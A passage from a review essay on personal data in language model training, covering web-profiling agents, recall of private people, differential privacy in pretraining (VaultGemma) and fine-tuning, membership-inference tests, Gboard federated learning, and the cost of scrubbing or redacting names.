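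Replacing names in training data wouldn't stop a model with good search tools from finding personal information. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation, searches the live web and assembles a profile. The agent was more than 90% accurate, took under ten minutes and cost less than $3 per person.

A person can ask a website to correct or remove a page, and a model that searches afterwards should reflect the change, whereas a developer can't reliably delete a fact from a trained model. But Chen and colleagues describe cases in which AI search services kept showing profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.

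### Whether recalling private people is a capability at all

One argument for counting knowledge of private people as a capability is that users want it. Somebody might reasonably ask a chatbot about a local historian, a small landlord or the author of an obscure paper, and a model that answers is more useful than one that doesn't. Search isn't always available, for example when a model runs on a laptop with no connection. There is also no clear line between private and public people. Li's less-cited researchers are private by most standards, but a student looking for an expert would want a model to be able to name them. Some private people also become public later, such as an obscure councillor who becomes a minister.

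The main argument against keeping names is that models are bad at recalling facts about people. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus, a computer scientist who says he isn't widely known, asked 29 models for his biography and checked the answers himself. Thirteen made no errors, though some of those may just have been cautious. Others gave him a false birth date, the wrong universities, research he never did and prizes he never won, and Grok 4 got nine facts wrong. The test covers only one person, but he is well placed to check the answers.

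A false statement about a little-known person can hurt someone who has no idea that a model is talking about them, while the user who asked loses very little by having to look the person up. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models tend to lump rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well they can reconstruct any one person's details. Such a model is a poor source on these people and can still leak some of their data. Contact details are the extreme case, since few users would miss a model's ability to repeat them, even though a benchmark could score it as recall. Subramani and colleagues found that even a Pythia model with 160 million parameters repeated 2.7% of their test identifiers word for word, and that the share grew with model size and longer training.

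The arguments against recall from memory seem stronger for most private people, and weaker the closer someone is to public life. Users asking about private people need a correct, current answer with a source, which search provides better than memory does. Search also greatly weakens the argument about future ministers, because a model can look up a councillor once the councillor matters. Recall matters more for people who are already public, and the experiment with labels shows that a model trained without any names would lose almost all of it.

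A developer could keep the names of people who have, say, a Wikipedia page and replace everyone else's. That would require software that can tell a famous Jordan from an obscure one, and it would not protect private people whom readers can recognise without a name. It would still be much milder than the treatment in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, and should preserve most of the recall that users care about. Nobody seems to have published a matched training run that tests this.

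## What a formal privacy guarantee costs in pretraining

Unlike scrubbing and pseudonymisation, which change the text a model learns from, differential privacy (DP) changes the training procedure so that no single piece of text can have much effect on the finished model. Feldman's theory of rare examples predicts that this reduces accuracy. For language models, the best evidence of how much is VaultGemma, which Google trained with DP from the first step and released in September 2025. It is much weaker than similar models trained without DP, though a shortage of personal data is probably not the main reason.

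### What the guarantee promises

Training involves chance, for instance in which examples the model sees first, so one corpus could produce many slightly different models. DP compares two corpora that are identical except that one contains an extra piece of text, such as Dorota Finch's bakery notice. It requires both corpora to be about equally likely to produce any given kind of model. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, give the usual definition. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two such corpora D and D′ and any set Y of possible results,

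Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ

Pr stands for probability, and e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε, limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. The rule must hold whichever of the two corpora contains the notice.

Suppose a model trained without the notice has a one-in-a-million chance of producing Dorota's phone number when asked for it. With ε = 2, adding the notice can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. With ε = 8 the limit is about 3,000 in a million, and with ε = 16 there is effectively no limit, because e^16 is almost nine million. Researchers often use budgets of 8 or 16 anyway, and large budgets may still help in practice. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that a budget of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against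 someone trying to learn whether a text was in the corpus, but that earlier work found even larger budgets effective against attempts to reconstruct the text.

The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. It also holds after any later changes a developer makes to the model, provided they don't use the protected data again.

### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, the software works out a gradient for each batch of examples. A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, and it gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions. DP-SGD, the standard way to train with DP, changes how the software calculates the gradient:

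1. The software picks each batch at random, giving every example in the corpus the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. It clips each of these gradients. If the gradient's overall length is above a fixed limit, the software shrinks it to that limit. With two parameters and a limit of 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). An unusual example, such as a page full of unfamiliar phone numbers, therefore can't change the model more than any other.
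4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every parameter. The size of the noise depends on the clipping limit, which is the most that one example can contribute.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters as usual.

Each update still reveals a little about the data. A program called a privacy accountant adds up these privacy losses over the whole run, using the amount of noise, the chance that an example enters a batch and the number of updates. A developer usually chooses ε first, then uses the accountant to calculate how much noise is needed.

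Separate gradients take extra memory, but McKenna and colleagues argue that a well-written implementation keeps the computation they add small. Most of the extra computation in private training comes from the large batches.

### Why private training needs huge batches

Step 4 adds the same amount of noise whatever the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves the noise in the average of the clipped gradients. McKenna and colleagues call this averaged noise the noise-batch ratio and treat it as the main influence on how well a private model learns.

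The effect of the noise depends heavily on batch size. To train VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, Google added noise to each parameter's summed gradient with a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. With batches of about 518,000 sequences, the noise in the averaged gradient had a length of roughly 4% of the clipping limit. With batches of 1,000, it would have been about 19 times as long as the limit, and therefore at least 19 times as long as the useful part of the gradient.

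Larger batches have drawbacks as well. Each sequence enters more batches, which uses up the privacy budget faster, so beyond a certain size the benefit fades. That size grows in proportion to the number of people in the data. Larger batches also use more computing power, which McKenna and colleagues estimate with a standard formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × number of updates

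A developer with a fixed amount of computing power who wants bigger batches has to train a smaller model or make fewer updates. To find the best compromise, the team trained BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They trained with 18 levels of noise and with none, and measured the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the hidden words. They then fitted a function to the results and combined it with a privacy accountant to predict the loss for other settings.

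The best private models are much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the ideal private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the ideal ordinary model. A common rule of thumb for ordinary training is 20 tokens of training text per parameter. With privacy budgets between 1 and 10, the best ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. A developer who follows the ordinary rules for private training gets a very poor model at most privacy budgets.

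The table shows the lowest loss the team predicts for different numbers of people, each contributing one sequence, when the developer has all the computing power that would help.

| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

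Training on data from ten times as many people makes up for a privacy budget 16 times smaller. The loss is 1.66 both with 10 million people at ε = 64 and with 100 million people at ε = 4. With a billion people, a strong guarantee raises the loss very little compared with a weak one. Adding computing power alone eventually stops helping, and the developer then has to relax the guarantee or find data from more people.

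Staab and colleagues are concerned that DP makes developers want more data. McKenna and colleagues illustrate the scale with a billion-parameter model, which a developer could train well with ε of about 10 and data from a billion people. The method that best protects each person therefore works best when the developer collects text from as many people as possible, which is in tension with a legal duty to use no more personal data than necessary.

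The predictions depend on some shortcuts, such as running every experiment with a batch of 1,024 and lowering the noise to simulate larger batches. When the team checked this on their smallest model, the actual batch size had a separate effect that they couldn't fully explain. The best evidence for the general approach is that a revised version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

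### What VaultGemma can do

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13-trillion-token corpus as its Gemma 2 models. The corpus consists of web pages, code and scientific articles, mostly in English. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google had already filtered some personal information out of it. The developers split the corpus into sequences of 1,024 tokens, shorter than they would otherwise have chosen, so that they could use larger batches. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

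Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Each update used 517,989 sequences on average, and the model processed about 53 trillion tokens over the full run, or 53,000 per parameter. It went through the corpus roughly four times. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model processed less than a third as much text in total.

The report compares the result with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

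| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions, answered from memory) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC, easy science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC, hard science questions | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
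| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |

In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, two of the model's developers say that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier (Sinha and McKenna, 2025). The table mostly supports this, although GPT-2 clearly beats VaultGemma on HellaSwag. GPT-2's score on the hard science questions is far above the 28.2 that Luo and colleagues measured for the same model, so the test may have been run differently.

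VaultGemma's losses relative to Gemma 3 go well beyond memorised facts. On TriviaQA, which tests closed-book recall, the score falls from 39.75 to 11.24, a loss of almost three quarters. The SIQA score falls only from 49.28 to 46.16, but SIQA is hard for models this small. Its questions have three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33%, and Gemma 3 scores only 16 points above that. Measured from the guessing rate, VaultGemma loses about a fifth of Gemma 3's score on SIQA and about three fifths on HellaSwag. On the hard science questions, which mostly have four options, it barely beats guessing.

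It is uncertain how much of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B comes from DP, because Gemma 3 is a later model with a different corpus and training recipe. Ramesh and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, and that no model trained without DP matches VaultGemma in both data and size. They considered training a matched pair themselves, but the batches required were too large for a university laboratory.

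A much smaller experiment comes close to a matched comparison. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens of web text, with and without a privacy guarantee of ε = 8. With batches of 1,024 sequences and Adam, a widely used method for updating the parameters, the ordinary model reached a loss of 4.82 and the private one 6.33. A loss of 4.82 is equivalent to choosing among about 124 equally likely next tokens, and 6.33 to choosing among about 560. The gap would probably be larger if the ordinary model had used batches of 32 to 64, which work best for ordinary training.

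That is a severe loss, but the corpus had only about 586,000 sequences. The scaling laws predict that DP harms performance especially badly with so little data, so the result is weak evidence of how much a developer with billions of sequences would lose. Gaponov and colleagues also tested whether Muon, a newer way of updating the parameters, would narrow the gap. It helped with small batches, but the best private result still came from Adam.

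Nobody seems to have released a larger or clearly better language model pretrained with DP since VaultGemma. In the June 2026 conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still presented VaultGemma as the proof that DP works at production scale. Other researchers are trying to reduce the compute needed to set up private training. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) found a way to tune the learning rate on a small private model and use it for a larger one, which saves many trial runs. They tested the method on models up to GPT-2, so it may be a while before it is used on models that people would choose over an ordinary one.

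### More invented facts

Ramesh and colleagues found that private models not only know less but also make up more. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles, split each generated article into claims and had another language model check the claims against the real article. The share of supported claims is the FactScore, which OpenAI also used for biographies.

In the fine-tuning part of the study, the researchers further trained GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model whose original training text ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that could not have been in the original training text. The table gives the average FactScore for those articles.

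| Model | AI articles (%) | Science articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on the AI articles by 4.8 points. With ε = 16 the gain was 0.9 points, and with ε = 8 the model did slightly worse than before fine-tuning. On the science articles, both private models gained a little over a third as much as the ordinary one. The differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning are statistically significant, except on the AI articles at ε = 16.

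Some of the made-up claims were elaborate. When asked about the AI system AlphaEvolve, the model with ε = 16 wrote an article about a first-person shooter with missions, weapons and two types of enemy. The ordinary model was also wrong, but its answer, a tool for designing molecules, was closer. Scores on articles from GPT-J's original training text barely changed, so DP did not harm the model's existing knowledge.

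Five computer science students then checked a sample of 30 AI topics by hand. For topics on which both models had a FactScore of at least 50%, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. FactScore may therefore understate the problem, although the students' judgments of individual claims often differed from the automatic ones.

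Ramesh and colleagues think the cause is that noise spreads a model's predictions more evenly over possible next words. They reproduced the effect in a toy model that learned simple combinations of a person, a food and a place, of which 2,000 were true and 23,000 false. The more noise they added to the model's counts, the more often it produced false combinations. GPT-J showed a similar pattern after private fine-tuning, because more words were plausible candidates at each step. They connect this to a theoretical result that a model whose confidence matches the evidence must produce false facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Facts that appear once are the one-off examples in Feldman's theory, and private training has to treat them almost as if they were absent from the data.

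They also tested VaultGemma in the same way, without any fine-tuning.

| Model | AI articles (%) | Science articles (%) | Older Wikipedia articles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma is significantly less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models on all three sets. On the science set, it does no better than GPT-2 XL, even though VaultGemma was probably trained on the articles in that set and GPT-2 XL came out in 2019, before any of them existed. VaultGemma's lead over GPT-2 on the AI set is also unimpressive, because GPT-2's training data could not have covered most of the topics.

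A model trained with differential privacy is less likely to reveal a true detail about a private person that appeared once in its training data, but it may be more likely to invent false details when asked about that person. The study didn't test this directly because it used encyclopaedia topics.

### How often a fact has to appear

The study's last experiment measured how many times a model trained with DP must see a fact to learn it. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria, so that no model could know them in advance. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. They used an already trained GPT-2 to imitate fine-tuning and one with random starting parameters to imitate pretraining.

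Without noise, the already trained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With noise equivalent to ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned nothing even at 60 repetitions per pass, or 900 over the whole run. The randomly initialised model learned facts only with the weakest guarantee, about ε = 1,311, and 30 repetitions. The paper gives two different thresholds for the trained model with that guarantee, 7 repetitions and 30, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

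Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models will rarely learn facts from sensitive data, because few facts appear there often enough. But applying the thresholds to a large corpus would be wrong.

The data set had only 580 sentences per pass, and the batches had 64. Even at the weakest guarantee, the noise in the averaged gradient was more than 1,000 times as large for each parameter, relative to the clipping limit, as in VaultGemma's training. VaultGemma has a far stricter budget than any in this experiment and still answers 11% of the quiz questions, so it clearly learned some facts. The experiment is good evidence that models lose rare facts first and that a stricter guarantee requires more repetitions, but it can't show whether VaultGemma needed ten mentions of a fact or ten thousand.

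### The guarantee covers sequences, not people

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Sinha and McKenna, in practice the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply one that appears in many.

That would protect Dorota Finch if her notice appeared once. If five sites copied it, the corpus would contain five sequences about her, and DP would protect each one separately. Each copy multiplies the limit on what the model can reveal. At ε = 2, the limit is a factor of about 7.4 for one sequence, 55 for two, and 22,000 for five, which is no real protection. The same problem affects someone who wrote two hundred forum posts under one name.

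Google's data preparation makes the unit even less like a person. Google packed short documents together into one sequence and split long ones across several, so a long court judgment about one defendant might fill a dozen units. It also included some documents up to seven times to get more text from good sources, and each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. Thorough deduplication would therefore make the guarantee more meaningful.

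Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the finished model the first 50 tokens of about a million randomly chosen training passages and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, although every ordinary Gemma model had some. But most randomly chosen passages appear only once or a few times in the training data, and the guarantee is strongest for these.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested models on passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%. DP reduced the copying of repeated text by about 30%, which is useful but far from the zero copying in Google's test. Neither result contradicts the guarantee, because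 it never covered repeated passages as a group.

Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 simple prompts asking for the contact details of people with common names. In two cases the answer matched a real person they found on the web. They don't call this memorisation, because they can't search Google's corpus and a common name with a plausible employer could match somebody by chance.

A developer can choose a larger privacy unit, such as everything one user has written. McKenna and colleagues warn that a user-level guarantee may be needed, and Sinha and McKenna say it would be better wherever data clearly belongs to particular users. A web crawl has no reliable record of who wrote what or whom a page is about, but Meta knows which account every Facebook post came from, so user-level DP was at least conceivable for the posts in the Cologne case. It would still not cover people who appear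 in other users' posts, and would lower quality further because one limit would have to cover everything a prolific user had written.

### Why the cost is not the value of personal data

VaultGemma's lower scores don't measure how much capability a model loses without personal data. DP-SGD clips the gradient from every sequence and adds noise during training, whether the sequences contain medical histories or sorting algorithms. Even a corpus containing only chemistry would produce a worse model with DP than without it.

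VaultGemma did worse than Gemma 3 on everything in the table, including common sense about physical objects. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, by contrast, recall collapsed but reading and common sense did not suffer. If VaultGemma's losses came from missing information about people, we would expect them to be concentrated in recall. The other losses more likely arose because noise makes all learning less efficient, so the model learned less from its 53 trillion tokens than an ordinary one would. The two experiments differ so much in scale and method that this is only suggestive.

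If a future private model matched an ordinary one on every test, this would show only that the model did not need any particular sequence, which is all that DP guarantees. The model could still depend on millions of people's posts taken together, just as an opinion poll needs respondents but no particular one. Ganesh and colleagues found something similar with much smaller models, where one person's data could stand in for another's.

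DP answers only some legal objections. A developer who trains with DP still collects, stores and processes the personal data, and VaultGemma's training processed it about four times. DP does not satisfy critics such as Korff, who object to the collection itself. If the necessity test asks whether the developer could have achieved the purpose without personal data, DP does not help, because the developer still uses that data.

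But the EDPB also lets technical safeguards count towards necessity. Training with DP is plausibly less intrusive than training without it, because the finished model reveals less about each sequence. On current evidence, developers of general-purpose assistants can fairly argue that it is not equally effective. The only sizeable model trained with DP performs like a model from 2019, and even a court that required only adequate performance would struggle to call that adequate for a modern assistant. The argument is weaker for a narrow tool that works from supplied documents, because a small private model might be enough, and it gets weaker as private training improves.

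DP is easier to defend as a safeguard when a court weighs the developer's interest against people's rights, since it directly reduces the chance that the model will repeat something about them. But the strength of that defense depends on the unit the guarantee covers. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page says that its sequence-level guarantee "Helps ensure privacy compliance". That is defensible for a detail that appears in one sequence. For a person whose details are spread over fifty pages, a regulator would need to know what the model can reveal from all fifty, which VaultGemma's per-sequence ε of 2 doesn't measure.

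## What it costs to protect personal records in fine-tuning

A hospital that wants a model to summarise its notes usually fine-tunes someone else's pretrained model on its own records. These records are often more sensitive than web pages, and the model is more likely to memorise them. But DP reduces capability much less in fine-tuning than it did in VaultGemma, because the model has learned the language before it is trained on any protected records.

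### Why a pretrained model loses less

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues trained GPT-2 to turn short lists of facts about restaurants into sentences, starting once from its pretrained parameters and once from random ones. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the output matches sentences written by people.

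| Starting point | Without DP | With ε = 8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 69.5 | 63.2 | 6.3 |
| Random parameters | 65.7 | 24.2 | 41.5 |

Pretraining adds about 4 points without differential privacy (DP) and 39 with it. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) compares training to walking downhill among several valleys, some much deeper than others. At the start, the slope towards the best valley is slight, so the noise DP adds can easily send the model into a worse one. Once in a good valley, the model can get close to the bottom even with noise.

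In one paper's speech recognition experiment, a model trained without differential privacy (DP) on a tenth of the recordings, and then with DP on the rest, ended in the same valley of the loss landscape as a model trained on all of them without DP. A model trained with DP from the beginning ended in a different valley. The paper also proves that for some tasks neither a small public dataset nor a much larger private one is enough, but the two together are.

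Another explanation is the amount of noise. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it updates, so the overall length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters updated. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, therefore froze the pretrained parameters and trained only small additions to them. LoRA, one such method, trains two thin matrices whose product is the correction to a large parameter matrix. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. If the thin matrices are 16 wide, they have only 32,000 entries in total, and the noise is between five and six times shorter.

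At first, the choice of fine-tuning method seemed to matter a great deal. On four language tasks, Yu and colleagues' 125-million-parameter model averaged 91.8% without differential privacy (DP), 87.2% with private LoRA and 68.5% with private training of all its parameters. But Li and colleagues got good results from private full training by using larger batches and better settings. On the restaurant task, full training scored 63.2 and LoRA 63.4, which is practically equal. Larger models also did better under DP, although they receive more noise.

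Yu and colleagues then added a note that attributed their low figure to poor settings and numerical precision. They also called it an intriguing question why the amount of noise mattered so little. Small additions to the model save memory and are easier to get right, but the pretrained starting point probably explains most of the difference.

### Scores with a privacy guarantee

Both teams tested RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model, on the same four tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

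| Task | Without DP | Yu and colleagues, ε = 6.7 | Li and colleagues, ε = 8 | Li and colleagues, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 90.2 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 96.4 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Judging whether two questions mean the same | 92.2 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| Judging whether a sentence answers a question | 94.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

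The losses range from about one point to nearly six. Tightening the privacy budget from 8 to 3 adds at most one point to the loss and makes the formal limit on what the model can reveal about a record nearly 150 times stricter. The datasets had about 60,000 to 400,000 examples, far fewer than private pretraining needs.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat model on about 130,000 examples of small talk and asked people to rate its replies. The average rating was 3.26 without DP, 3.09 with ε = 8 and 2.82 with ε = 3, compared with 3.74 for replies written by people. The difference between no DP and ε = 8 is within the margin of error.

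Researchers soon applied the approach to much larger models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with ε = 1. But most of the tasks tested involve judging text that the user supplies, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model can learn new facts from the records. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning loses most of the gain when a model has to learn such facts. It therefore works much better for a bank that wants its model to sort complaints by topic than for one that wants it to remember individual cases.

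### How much the guarantee protects in practice

Whether the privacy guarantee is worth losing those points depends on how well it works. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, mainly on a billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Pile. They fine-tuned it on six datasets with four methods, then tried to identify which records it had trained on. In the stronger attack, the attacker fine-tunes a similar model on similar records for comparison. In the weaker one, the attacker has only the public base model.

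The table shows the chance, averaged over the methods, that an attack ranks a record from the fine-tuning data above one from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Attack | Fine-tuning data | Without DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Resembles the Pile | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Stronger | Differs from the Pile | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weaker | Resembles the Pile | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
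| Weaker | Differs from the Pile | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Differential privacy helps a lot against both attacks, but the stronger one still works fairly well at ε = 8. Records that resemble the pretraining text are more exposed, even if the model never saw those records in pretraining. Exposure also depends on the fine-tuning method. On computer code, with models of equal quality, the stronger attack scored 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against fine-tuning of all parameters. Marek and colleagues recommend privacy budgets (ε) below 0.1.

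The figures for ε = 0.1 need some caution. Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZero*, give the formula for the best success rate that a guarantee allows an attacker who starts from even odds:

highest success rate = 1 − (1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 8 this limit is 99.97%, so the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing and the protection in the table is empirical. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and the ranking score is likewise capped at 0.525, so an average of 0.61 or 0.64 should be impossible. Perhaps the records inside and outside the fine-tuning data differed systematically and the attack picked up on this, or the training didn't deliver the stated guarantee. If the records did differ, that could also inflate the scores at ε = 8.

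Ertan and colleagues propose an alternative to DP for strict privacy budgets. Their software nudges the model in a random direction, checks whether this makes its predictions better or worse, and uses only that yes-or-no answer for the update. On models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, the strictest version came within two points of the same kind of training without protection. But the method hides only which half of a pool of records the developer chose to train on. The attacker may know the whole pool, and each update uses all of it. A hospital may need to hide that a patient is in the pool at all, which this method doesn't do.

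### Protecting a whole person

Most of these experiments protect one record at a time, so, as with VaultGemma's sequences, the protection gets weaker the more records a person has. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses a larger privacy unit, which is everything one device contributes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trained more than twenty models for it, most of which suggest the next word. Training works in rounds:

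1. At least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered network fetch the current model.
2. Each phone trains it briefly on what its owner has typed and sends back the change to the model.
3. The software clips each change, so a heavy typist has no more influence than an occasional one.
4. The server adds up the changes, adds noise and updates the model.

A phone can take part in more than one training round, and each time it reveals a little more about its owner. Google therefore makes phones wait before they take part again, and the wait can be longer when there are more phones. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, a phone can wait at most about 153 rounds, so over 3,000 rounds it may take part 20 times. With 16.6 million, the largest group Xu and colleagues list, it would take part no more than twice. Smaller languages have fewer phones, so their speakers get either weaker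 protection or a worse model, the same problem Feldman's theory predicts for rare examples.

Gboard's privacy guarantees are moderate, with ε between about 4.5 and 15.6 per device by a standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Its models are also tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Gboard shows that user-level differential privacy works for a simple task with millions of users, but it is weak evidence that a company could fine-tune an assistant this way on data from a few thousand customers.

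Google has since changed the system so that phones upload encrypted text, which only published programs running in protected hardware can decrypt (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Because the server holds all the data before training starts, it can use each phone's data equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. The new models are more accurate than the old ones and have smaller privacy budgets. But the typed text now leaves the phone, so people have to trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses.

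Differential privacy (DP) allowed Microsoft to use more personal data for its SwiftKey keyboard. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) explains that privacy rules such as the GDPR had limited the company to typing data from 2018 or earlier, and that it used DP to train on newer text. Legally, DP was a safeguard that made further processing acceptable. This example doesn't show that Microsoft could do without the data.

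### Scrubbing records before fine-tuning

Even a user-level guarantee protects only the people who contribute text, not those they write about. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) distinguish between protecting a text's author and protecting the people it is about.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European human rights cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They then generated about four million tokens from each model and counted how many identifiers from the training data appeared, excluding those the base model already produced. The table shows the results for the 774-million-parameter model.

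| Training data | Identifiers extracted without DP | With ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |

An identifier that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often. After a model was trained on court cases without differential privacy (DP), roughly three in ten of the identifiers it produced came from the training data. With DP, about three in a hundred did, so an attacker would have little reason to believe that any particular identifier was real.

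Lukas and colleagues also trained models on scrubbed versions of the text. They combined two detectors, including Presidio, to find 21 types of identifier and replaced each one detected with the same mask. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On the court cases, scrubbing raised perplexity by about as much as DP with ε = 8.

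That is a surprisingly large loss for a treatment that many developers regard as routine, but the team's scrubbing was harsh. Milder versions, such as consistent stand-ins, keep more useful information, but the team notes that they also make people easier to recognise. Perplexity also gets worse when a model fails to guess names, though most users of a legal assistant wouldn't want it to guess them anyway.

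### When the missing detail is the answer

The effect of scrubbing depends heavily on the task. In the Amazon study *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (2024), Pal, Bhargava and colleagues replaced names, places, organisations, dates, times, ID numbers, email addresses and titles of works with generic labels. They fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2, on original and redacted versions of several datasets. These are the scores for BART.

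| Task | Trained and tested on original text | Trained and tested on redacted text | Trained on original, tested on redacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Sorting contract clauses | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 85.9 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Judging whether two questions mean the same | 90.4 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
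| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 74.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

Removing the director's name from a film review doesn't change how enthusiastic it is. But the questions "How old is Rome?" and "How old is Athens?" become identical when the same label replaces both cities. In question answering, the answer is often a name or a date, and a passage about three people uses the same label for all of them. GPT-2 lost less on this task, falling from 55.8 to 48.7, but its score was lower to begin with.

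The model did better on most tasks when its fine-tuning data was redacted the same way as the text it later worked on. A company that redacts incoming documents should therefore redact its fine-tuning data the same way.

Pal and colleagues also gave redacted questions to larger models without training them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on school maths problems fell from 96.9% to 44.6%, but only to 90.1% when the team redacted just names, places and organisations and kept numbers, dates and times. On questions about dates, its score fell from 92.8% to 40.6%, but only to 86.3% when just names were missing. These tests measure the effect of removing information from the prompt, so they don't show what a model learns from redacted text. But they suggest that a developer can often avoid most of the loss by keeping the types of detail the task requires.

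The large drop on questions about a passage probably comes more from the generic labels than from the absence of real names, since the consistent labels in *Knowledgeless Language Models* caused no such drop.

### Clinical notes

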